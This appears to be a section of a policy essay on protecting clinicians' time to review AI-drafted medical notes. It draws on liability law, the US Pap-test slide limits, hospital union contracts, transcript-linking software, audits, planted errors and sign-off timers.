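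In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter argued that clinicians' vigilance, which fades when a system is usually right, is too limited to be the main protection against AI errors. A legal duty to review AI output may make a doctor want to find every error, but it doesn't improve her memory of a visit from six patients earlier.

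Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes supports legal limits on how much one person may review. The physicians were responsible for what they signed, but transcriptionists had already made most of the corrections. A doctor who signs an AI draft has the same responsibility but no transcriptionist to correct the draft first.

There is still good reason to hold the clinician responsible for the note, because she is often the only person who can say whether the patient's joint was swollen. But making her responsible for checking drafts doesn't settle how many she can check properly in a day, and someone else usually decides how many she gets.

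### Liability without control over the workload

A manager sets the clinic's schedule and the hospital chooses the AI scribe, but the doctor signs the note. If she signs unread drafts to keep up, she faces a civil penalty under the Texas law of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and up to $25,000 for each knowing one. Her licensing body may also discipline her after three violations. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from a liability insurer for physicians, warns that repeat offenders can lose their licences. The Texas law doesn't require her employer to give her time to review the drafts. Under the California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024), physicians who violate the law answer to the state's medical boards.

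Employers bear some of the financial risk of a missed error, since US hospitals are often liable for the negligence of doctors they employ. The doctor's insurance may also cover a claim against her, but neither the hospital nor the insurer can serve a licence suspension for her.

The penalties may also be too small or too unlikely to outweigh the pressure to work fast. In the earlier pay example, a doctor who spent two more minutes on each note lost about $38,000 a year in bonus. A single $5,000 penalty would cost her much less, although a regulator might treat each unread note as a separate violation. The regulator would also have to find out about the violation, and the Texas law requires an investigation only when there is a credible allegation. A patient whose note is wrong but plausible has little reason to make one.

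Clinicians may also soon have less information about the AI tools that advise them. According to the report HealthDay carried, federal officials have proposed dropping "model cards", which show clinicians how developers built and tested these tools. The officials point out that few clinicians looked at the cards. The American College of Physicians, a professional body, replied that a lack of clarity could weaken clinicians' trust and increase their liability expenses. A model card might help a doctor know what kinds of error to look for, though it can't show whether a particular note is right.

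### The 100-slide limit in US laboratories

In a Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cervical cells for cancer or early signs of it. Most slides are normal, so cytotechnologists must stay attentive for long periods to catch the rare abnormal one, much like people reviewing AI drafts that are mostly accurate. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the limit on how many slides one person may screen to a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report about "Pap mills" that gave cytotechnologists an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid them by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the following year.

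The current rule is section 493.1274 of Title 42 of the federal regulations. According to the government's online edition, the eCFR, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and those 100 must take at least an eight-hour workday. The limit applies to the person, so someone who works at two laboratories has to add up the slides from both. For a shorter day, the maximum shrinks in proportion:

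maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

A screener who spends four hours at the microscope may examine 50. The laboratory has to record both her slides and her hours.

Each screener also has a personal limit, which may be lower than 100. A supervising pathologist sets it according to the screener's accuracy and must reassess it at least every six months. To measure accuracy, a second person re-examines at least 10% of the cervical cases the screener judged normal, and the supervisor compares her readings of abnormal slides with his own. The re-examined cases include a random selection and some from patients at higher risk, and the laboratory can't report their results until the re-examination is finished.

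The limit of 100 slides came from expert consensus, not from an experiment, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Gutierrez also presented timings of 102 cytotechnologists by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which the median time for a full examination was close to the 4.8 minutes that 100 slides in eight hours allow. Half of the examinations took the median time or longer, and a limit based on the slower ones would have been lower.

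### Counting slides that a machine has searched first

From 2003, software could search a slide and choose the parts for the screener to look at. The first such product, the ThinPrep Imaging System, selects 22 fields of view (Faison, 2012). If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, she reports the slide as negative without examining the rest. If something looks wrong, she examines the whole slide.

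When the FDA approved ThinPrep, it allowed up to 200 slides a day. A competing product, FocalPoint, later received a limit of 170. But the instructions didn't explain how to count a slide that a screener had examined both ways. Paxton reports that government inspectors counted these slides differently from inspectors for the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories. CMS, which enforces the limits, kept finding inconsistent counts and asked the FDA to clarify in August 2009.

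In July 2010, the FDA published a method for counting the slides a screener reviews. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, as one if she examines the whole slide, and as one and a half if she does both. These counts correspond to 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes. The agency had also learned that supervisors weren't setting individual limits for screeners, as the law required. It warned that excessive workloads made screeners less able to detect cancer and its precursors.

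One of the FDA's examples shows how the count works for a screener who examines some slides by hand and others with the machine.

| Type of examination | Slides | Each counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional smear, by hand | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Liquid-based slide, by hand | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Machine's selection only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Machine's selection, then the whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
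| Whole day | 115 | | 95 |

The screener has handled 115 slides, which count as 95. That is within the federal limit if she spent eight hours examining them, but over it if she spent seven and a half, because the maximum for that time is 93.75. She would exceed a personal limit of 90 in either case. Under the looser reading of the old instructions, her 80 machine-assisted slides would have used less than half of a separate allowance of 200.

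The rule still causes disagreement. According to Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories for the College, some people in the field think a slide examined both ways should count as one, because the screener already has a sense of it from the machine's selection when she examines the whole slide. They also object that the higher count penalises her for finding something abnormal. The higher count protects the extra time a suspicious slide needs, but it also gives a laboratory that wants to process as many slides as possible a reason to prefer fewer full examinations.

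### Lower limits and their reasons

The American Society of Cytopathology considers 100 machine-assisted slides a day too many. Its recommendations, published in the College's magazine CAP Today, set a maximum average of 70 a day across a laboratory, counted by the FDA's method. A screener should spend no more than seven hours a day on Pap tests, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch, and shouldn't use the breaks for data entry or other tasks.

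The society also recommends that screeners examine the whole slide in at least 15% of machine-assisted cases, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. Studies had found that screeners with heavier workloads did fewer full examinations and missed more abnormalities. A screener who views 100 machine-assisted slides and examines 20 of them in full reaches the recommended maximum, because 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70.

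The article cites 2010 research by Elsheikh and colleagues, in which raising the workload above 100 slides a day with ThinPrep significantly reduced accuracy. This evidence about workload is more direct than any available for AI-drafted notes. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College's cytopathology committee, told Paxton that a laboratory should decide what share of abnormal slides it wants to detect, then set a workload limit that lets screeners detect that share. Setting a limit this way for clinical notes would require an experiment with planted errors, which nobody appears to have done.

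Others wanted more flexibility. Roberson (2012) told a federal advisory committee that the 100-slide rule dated from before automated screening and should leave room for new technology. Gutierrez later proposed personal weights, which the imaging system would calculate from how long each screener had recently taken per slide. This could suit quick, accurate screeners, but a screener who started rushing would get lower weights and so could examine more slides, unless someone also measured her accuracy. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the government's timings, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

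New York has its own limit of 80 cervical slides a day. A laboratory director may raise it to 96 for an experienced screener with a good record. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the limit to 100 and dropping this special approval, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). Personal limits based on accuracy would remain. The new limit would match the federal maximum, which is well above the average that the society recommends.

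### When a maximum becomes a target

Under the federal rule, the maximum of 100 slides a day "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". The FDA repeated the warning in 2010. At least one hospital laboratory, UnityPoint Health Methodist, has a written policy against setting a daily quota of 100 slides.

One reason for the warnings was that some people, Moriarty said, saw the limits as "something to shoot for". She recalled rumours that owners would make screeners stay until they had finished 200 machine-assisted slides, but didn't know of anyone who did this. She also doubted that most screeners reached the maximum on an ordinary day, because few spend eight hours at the microscope.

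Bredt estimated that supervisors set the personal limits of 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists at the legal maximum. Most may be accurate enough to justify that limit, but it seems unlikely that so many would have the same one if supervisors set it individually. The maximum seems to have become the default, even if it hasn't become a quota.

Enforcement was also less strict than the rule. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory discover on its own that someone had examined too many slides. Laboratories checked the total against the limit of 100 but forgot to adjust the limit for the hours worked. When inspectors found a breach, the laboratory had to re-examine every slide the person had screened that day, which gave it a good reason to avoid another breach.

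Moriarty cites the workload limits as one of the main reasons cytology has improved since 1988. She also mentions retrospective reviews, which the same reforms introduced, so the effect of the limits alone is hard to isolate.

California's SB 362, in force since January 2022, prohibits community pharmacies from setting quotas for pharmacists and pharmacy technicians, such as a required number of prescriptions to fill. It doesn't limit how many prescriptions they may fill, so a pharmacist without a quota can still have to work through a long queue alone.

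A similar law for AI drafts could stop a hospital from judging doctors by how many notes they finish in an hour or how little time they spend editing. It would help the salaried doctor who looked slow because she read the transcripts, but it wouldn't reduce the number of patients she has to see. It could also conflict with wRVU contracts, whose bonus thresholds are volume targets.

### What could apply to AI drafts

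A slide is a convenient unit because most slides take a fairly predictable time to review. AI drafts vary much more, from a two-line reply to a summary of a long chart. A limit on drafts would also limit visits, so some patients would wait longer for an appointment. Clinicians could avoid the limit by typing their own notes, but that might leave them with even less time.

Regulators or hospitals could count minutes instead, as the FDA's method does indirectly. In the earlier example, a clinician needs 1.7 minutes to read a draft and 6.7 minutes to read both the draft and its transcript. With 80 minutes for 20 notes, she can read every draft and compare nine with their transcripts, provided no draft needs correcting.

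A 15% minimum like the one for Pap tests would require her to compare three of the 20 drafts with their transcripts. Reading the drafts would take about 33 minutes and the three transcripts another 15, which would leave about a minute and a half per note for corrections. A Pap test screener examines the whole slide when she sees something suspicious, but a draft with a missing allergy may look normal, so some of the three would have to be chosen at random.

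A volume limit would suit radiology better, because each scan is a separate item and software already marks areas for the radiologist to inspect. A CT scan takes longer to read than a simple X-ray, so each type of scan would need its own weight. Using wRVUs as the weights would be easy but risky, because CMS can change them without measuring how long the work takes. It did this when it cut the value of most scans by 2.5%, which would have let radiologists under a wRVU limit read about 2.6% more of them.

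The 10% re-examination needs no unit. A hospital could have a second person compare a sample of each clinician's signed notes with the transcripts, and book fewer patients for anyone who misses too many errors. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied would have to make the comparison within 30 days, before it deletes its recordings. A doctor on a wRVU contract would lose pay if she were booked fewer patients, so she would have good reason to resist the audit unless her employer protected her income.

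## What health organisations have done to protect review time

Employers can give clinicians time to check AI output without a law requiring it. They can leave room in the schedule, pay for charting that runs late or buy software that makes errors quicker to find. A measure protects review time if it keeps time free for checking or makes a sound check quicker.

Clinicians should be told that AI makes mistakes, but a warning doesn't give them time to check its output. Daniel Yang, Kaiser Permanente's vice president for AI, told KFF Health News, "The technology is not perfect, and that's why physicians are reviewing it." At a conference that Healthcare Dive covered, Brenton Hill of the Coalition for Health AI, a standards group, said early users should be aware that AI will make mistakes.

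Measures also differ in how firmly they bind the employer. A union contract is binding because the union can challenge a breach. A stated policy is set out in an organisation's own documents, which it can usually change when it likes. A reported practice is one that someone has described, and it may end when a new manager arrives. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the employer and union measures described here reduce the number of errors clinicians miss.

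### Promises about the saved minutes

The Permanente Medical Group has come close to promising that it won't fill the time its AI scribe saves with more visits. Kristine Lee, one of the group's executives, said physicians could use the time however they chose and that the group didn't see the scribe as a tool for squeezing in more appointments (Robeznieks, *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, American Medical Association). It wanted to keep its doctors and attract new ones.

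This practice is reported in an interview, which would give a physician little basis for objecting if her manager added a patient to her list. The group's own account, on Permanente Medicine, says it aims to give physicians "more time spent delivering care, rather than documenting it". Either longer visits or more visits would meet that aim. Checking a draft is part of documentation, so the aim doesn't obviously protect time for it.

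A promise to let clinicians keep the time they save with AI also can't protect more review time than they save. Lee put the saving at an hour a day on average, enough to read 12 transcripts of 1,200 words. The group's later count of 22 seconds per encounter comes to about seven minutes over 20 visits, enough to read one transcript. The 16 minutes measured at five academic health systems would be enough for three.

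Those five systems also reportedly didn't require more visits in return for a scribe. Employers may have a financial reason to continue this practice. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that many health systems were softening their demands for a direct return on scribes because recruiting and retaining doctors costs so much. An employer that fills the saved time with more patients could lose some of the scribes' benefit for recruitment and retention.

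Seth Howard, an executive at the health record vendor Epic, told Healthcare Dive that health systems and doctors need to discuss where the time goes. He said other productivity improvements, such as fewer missed appointments, often leave physicians with more visits.

Freezing the length and number of appointments wouldn't be enough to protect review time. In the earlier example of an eight-hour day, if messages took 15 minutes longer, the doctor would have 65 minutes for her 20 notes instead of 80, even with the same appointments. An organisation could make a firmer promise by setting aside time for notes and reducing other work that cut into it. It could also hold the wRVU threshold steady, so that a doctor who spent that time on checking didn't lose her bonus.

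### Extra pay for late charting

Hospice nurses at Allina Health in Minnesota have negotiated payment for some of the time that careful documentation takes. *Hospice Nurses Reach Tentative Bargaining Agreement with Allina Health* (Hospice News, 2026) describes the terms, which the parties disclosed in October after two strikes. Nurses who have to work past their scheduled day to finish assigned patient care, expressly including charting, would earn one and a half times their normal pay. The employer would calculate this daily, so working fewer hours on another day wouldn't reduce the extra pay.

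The disclosed term does not mention AI, but it would apply to a nurse who stayed late to check an AI-drafted note. If she earns $50 an hour and spends an extra half hour on her notes, the agreement would require the employer that overfilled her day to pay her $37.50 for time she might otherwise have worked unpaid.

Allina could respond by giving nurses fewer visits, which would protect more review time, or by pressing them to finish sooner. The payment also starts only when the scheduled day ends, so it doesn't help a nurse who rushes through her drafts to leave on time, or her patients.

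### What the Kaiser agreement requires

In August 2025, Kaiser Permanente agreed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other staff. In *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) describe more than 150 hours of talks by a joint subgroup, which they observed. They call the result a landmark, but they were not entirely detached from it, because Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers before the talks.

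The text, which one of the unions published as UNAC/UHCP's *AI and Technology* (2025), contains one specific duty on monitoring, which requires Kaiser to inform the union of any new AI technology it will use to monitor productivity or performance. The parties also agreed to set up a task force within 120 days of ratification, with five members from each side. It can discuss planned tools and make recommendations, and may consider performance evaluation and discipline.

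The text does not mention workload or time for review. It describes AI as complementing clinical judgement "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but does not specify who decides what is appropriate or how long the evaluation may take.

The duty to inform could still help a careful reviewer. If Kaiser planned to use AI to rank nurses by how quickly they finished their notes, it would have to tell the union, which could object before managers mistook thorough checking for poor performance. But the article itself doesn't let the union block the plan, and a simple timer in the record system might not count as AI.

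Union representatives and managers disagreed most about when workers should become involved. According to Kochan and colleagues, the union representatives wanted to help define the problem a tool should solve. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because of confidentiality and because many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions. The agreement leaves the task force to work out a process. The timing matters for review because, before Kaiser buys a tool, nurses can ask for one whose output is easy to check. If they join at the training stage, they have to work with whatever Kaiser bought.

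A staffing term in the Kaiser contracts probably protects review time more than the contracts' article on AI does. Pasadena Now reports that registered nurses in Southern California won an end to what their union called "paper staffing". Kaiser had counted charge nurses, who coordinate the ward, and nurses covering breaks towards the required number of nurses per patient.

Suppose a ward has 25 patients and must have one nurse for every five. If the charge nurse counts as one of the five nurses but takes no patients, the other four care for more than six patients each. If the charge nurse isn't counted, five nurses care for five patients each. A nurse with half an hour to check handover summaries would then have six minutes per patient instead of four minutes and 48 seconds. The contracts run until 30 September 2029, according to UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements*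 (2026).

### The New York settlement

Nurses at three New York City hospital systems went on strike on 12 January 2026. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new three-year contracts on 11 February (Fortune, 2026), and nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian did the same ten days later. When the strike ended, their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), said the gains for more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals included AI safeguards.

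The NewYork-Presbyterian wording comes from Schreiber (2026), *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, on the World Socialist Web Site. The site is hostile to the union's leaders and opposed the deal, but the article quotes part of the clause directly.

A nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her own clinical judgement. She needs this authority when software underestimates how ill her patients are, but it doesn't give her time to check the software's output. She has to open the chart and discover that something is wrong before she can disagree with an AI-written handover summary.

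The other part covers jobs. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", the hospital and the union will "meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". The hospital has to hold these talks but can go ahead if they fail. The wording also wouldn't obviously cover a ward that kept all its nurses but gave each one more patients, which would also leave less time for checking AI output.

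A dispute at Montefiore shows how hard such terms can be to apply. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the union NYSNA objects to a plan to replace 12 utilization review nurses with AI software. These nurses read patients' charts and argue that insurers should cover the care doctors have ordered. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review".

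A union official called the plan a violation of the new contract. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*, Montefiore described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork and did not say whether it uses AI. Montefiore's AI clause may differ from NewYork-Presbyterian's, but under similar wording the union would have to show that the software was AI and had directly caused the job losses before the hospital had to meet.

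Staffing terms also have enforcement problems. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded NewYork-Presbyterian nurses about $400,000 for understaffing early in 2026, and that the hospital appealed and had not paid. The new contract schedules regular arbitration to settle staffing disputes faster, but a quick ruling would help a short-staffed ward only if the hospital acted on it.

### Other contracts

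Several other unions have negotiated a say in which tools hospitals introduce. In 2025, nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI technology before the hospital starts using it. Kane, NYSNA's executive director, calls this a first for nurses' contracts in New York. NYSNA reports that many contracts negotiated by National Nurses United affiliates include a right to bargain over new technology. These rights could lead to tools whose drafts are easier to check, but they don't reserve time for checking them.

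At Kaleida Health in Buffalo, a June 2025 bargaining proposal, 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), would require the employer to give notice of major new technology and let the union speak to staff who understand it. The proposal does not show what the final contract requires.

Unions and newspapers often describe contract terms on AI as guardrails. The Michigan Nurses Association uses the word for the June 2026 contract at Munson in Traverse City, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports similar protections at Allegheny General Hospital. The label could cover anything from a right to information to a limit on patients per nurse, so readers can tell little about review time without seeing the clause itself.

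Physicians have started to negotiate contracts as well. In April 2026, more than 600 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at Allina ratified their first contract, which covers scheduling as well as pay, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Allina Health Providers Ratify First Contract, Concluding Multi-Year Negotiations* (2026). In June, Doctors Council SEIU (2026) announced a first contract for more than 500 doctors at ChristianaCare in Delaware.

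LRI Online's *A Healthcare Checkup*, from a consultancy that advises employers, describes physician unions as quiet about AI and more vocal about pay and working conditions, including burnout from heavy workloads. That focus could help protect review time, because a contract that capped the number of visits in a session would leave clinicians time to check AI output even if it didn't mention AI.

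| Measure | Grade | What it does for review time |
|---|---|---|
| Permanente physicians choose how to use saved time | Reported practice | Keeps the saved minutes while managers leave schedules alone |
| Five academic systems required no extra visits | Reported practice | The same |
| Allina hospice nurses earn extra for late charting | Binding once ratified | Pays for checking after the scheduled day |
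| Kaiser stops counting charge and relief nurses towards ratios | Binding | Gives each nurse fewer patients |
| Kaiser informs the union of AI monitoring | Binding | No minutes, but may protect slow reviewers |
| NewYork-Presbyterian nurses may overrule AI | Binding | No minutes, but gives authority to act on an error |
| Northwell South Shore nurses review AI before its introduction | Binding | No minutes, but could lead to tools that are easier to check |

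### Links from the note to the conversation

Software can also protect review time by making a reliable check quicker. The transcript links in Abridge, the scribe that Aslim and colleagues studied, could do this. If each linked passage has 40 words, a clinician can read one in ten seconds. Checking five important statements, such as doses and allergies, would take 50 seconds, compared with five minutes to read the whole transcript. Over 20 visits, these checks would take just under 17 minutes, slightly more than a scribe saves in a day.

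These figures assume that the clinician knows which statements to check and that the linked passage is enough to show whether each one is correct. A clinician could check the thumb spica in the earlier example and still miss the error, because the link would lead to a passage that seemed to support the note, and the mistake would be clear only from the sentence after it.

The transcript may also be wrong. In Abridge's own tests, its speech recognition gets 12.7% of words wrong and captures 97% of medical terms. If a visit contains 40 medical terms, the transcript will miss about one on average. A note based on a misheard drug name would still match the transcript, so the clinician would have to play the recording to find the error.

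Abridge also draws on earlier notes and diagnoses in the patient's record. A statement taken from an old note may have no matching passage in the conversation, so the clinician has to search the chart or trust the draft.

Links from the transcript to the note could help clinicians catch omissions. The software could mark every transcript passage that the note used and leave the rest for the clinician to skim. If the note drew on 800 of 1,200 words, she could read the remaining 400 in 100 seconds. They would include an allergy that was mentioned in the visit but left out of the draft. Much of the unmarked text would be small talk, however, and a clinician who found nothing useful in the first 50 visits might stop looking.

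Clinicians have welcomed links in chart summaries, but no published experiment appears to show how many more errors clinicians catch when the links are included. A trial could give clinicians the same summaries with and without links, and the same number of minutes to review them.

### Software that checks the draft first

Abridge also uses a second AI model to check for statements the transcript doesn't support. The model rates each one on how far the transcript supports it, from direct support to outright contradiction, and on how much harm it could do if left uncorrected. The system then rewrites the statement, deletes it or dismisses the warning as mistaken.

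The company reports that this model detects 97% of fabrications in its internal tests, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That would be a large improvement if it held up in clinics, but the company designed the test, and Aslim and colleagues report the result without having checked it. The model is designed to detect statements that the transcript doesn't support, not omissions. If the transcript contained a misheard dose, that dose would appear well supported.

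Clinicians would be more likely to miss errors that the software can't detect if cleaner drafts led them to check less, as in the earlier model of review time.

A hospital could use the same ratings to focus the clinician's review time where an error could do most harm. The software could highlight a doubtful dose and prompt her to confirm it, instead of silently rewriting it. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the highest-risk mammograms similarly went to a second radiologist.

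Highlighting has failed before, even when the marks were few and clear. Physicians signed 16 of 217 dictated notes that still contained a transcriptionist's marks for inaudible words. Clinicians would probably click through the highlights if software marked 20 statements in every note, but if it marked only two, they might assume everything else was correct.

Preston and colleagues suggest another check that doesn't rely on anyone remembering the visit. They want organisations to decide how to resolve conflicts between the note, the doctor's orders and the structured parts of the record, such as the medication list. Software could flag a note that mentions a planned scan that nobody has ordered, while the doctor still remembers whether she meant to order it. These flags would raise some false alarms, because doctors sometimes enter orders after finishing the note.

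Preston and colleagues count 24 self-certified suppliers of ambient voice technology on an NHS registry and note that such software doesn't usually qualify as a medical device in the UK. A British hospital that wants linked passages or a comparison with orders will therefore probably have to ask for them when it chooses a product.

### Changing how the visit produces the note

Some improvements need no new software. Dina Capalongo, the doctor who saw Jeannine Urban in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now describes her physical examinations aloud so that the scribe can record them. When she listens to an artery in the neck, for example, she might say she hears no murmur. The finding then appears in the transcript, where anyone checking the note can see it.

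Describing findings aloud during an examination takes a few seconds, and patients often find it interesting. But Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon at the University of Minnesota, said that a running commentary can be insensitive when a patient is anxious during an uncomfortable examination. In those cases she relies on memory and records the finding after the visit.

Capalongo's practice also showed Urban the draft before she left. Checking it then helps because the doctor hasn't yet seen anyone else and the patient can point out errors such as a wrong dose. But reading a 400-word draft aloud or on a screen would take nearly two minutes, so a clinic would have to lengthen the appointment slightly or take the time from something else. A patient may also be too polite to correct her doctor or may not know what a medical term means.

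### Audits of signed notes

Audits, planted errors and timers show whether clinicians have enough time to review AI output, but they protect that time only if the hospital then changes the schedule, the staffing or the software.

A small audit in which a second person compares signed notes with their transcripts reveals little about any one clinician. If 5% of a doctor's signed notes contain a serious error, an audit of 20 notes has a 36% chance of including none of those notes. With 60 notes, the chance falls to 5%.

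Each comparison takes six minutes and 40 seconds per note, so 20 take a little over two hours and 60 take nearly seven. A hospital could hardly spare the time to do 60 for every doctor every month. It could instead pool notes from a whole clinic and compare busy sessions with quiet ones, which would be more useful for deciding how many patients to book.

Auditors who work from transcripts can't see findings that the clinician didn't say aloud. Clinicians may also take more care when they expect an audit, so the sample should come from weeks when they weren't expecting one.

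### Planted errors

An auditor who finds no errors can't tell whether the clinician caught them all or the drafts had none. A hospital could find out by planting errors in some drafts, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Planting errors may also keep clinicians alert by interrupting the long runs of correct output that make people complacent. If the software tells a clinician straight away that she has missed one, she learns of a lapse in her checking that she might not otherwise discover for years.

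The simulated inbox study shows that planting errors can work with realistic drafts. But it tested physicians in a single session and doesn't show whether planting errors regularly would improve checking.

Suppose a hospital plants one error a week among a doctor's 100 drafts. After 12 weeks, she has caught eight of the 12, or 67%. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%, so the hospital shouldn't rank her against her colleagues. Across 50 doctors it would have 600 results, enough to see whether crowded afternoons affect the share of errors doctors catch.

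Planting errors puts real patients' records at risk, and clinicians might learn what the planted errors look like. If the planted errors were always wrong doses, doctors would check doses and neglect everything else. Each planted error also takes up time that the clinician needs for real errors.

### Implausibly fast sign-offs

Record systems already log when clinicians open and sign notes, so a hospital could look for approvals that were too quick to involve reading:

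shortest plausible time = words in the draft ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

If nobody can usefully skim more than 600 words a minute, a 400-word draft needs at least 40 seconds, so the software would flag a note that a doctor signed after five seconds. A log of review times would have exposed Cigna's 1.2-second denials without anyone having to judge whether a particular decision was right.

A fast sign-off does not always mean the draft went unread, because the doctor may have read it in the AI scribe's own interface or on a phone before it reached the record.

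A worse problem is that clinicians who know about the timer can run it down without reading the draft. A doctor can open a draft, answer a message for 40 seconds and sign. Over 20 drafts, she would log more than 13 minutes of review without reading anything. If she simply waited instead, she would have less time for the notes she meant to check properly. The hospital's recorded review times would improve while the notes stayed the same or got worse.

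Hospitals could detect this by planting errors, because sign-off times would rise without any increase in the share of errors caught. They can also reduce the temptation by keeping the times out of individual appraisals and looking at them by session. If doctors sign half the notes from every Thursday afternoon clinic within seconds, the most likely explanation is that the clinic is too full. The hospital could take two patients off the Thursday list and see whether the doctors catch more of the planted errors.
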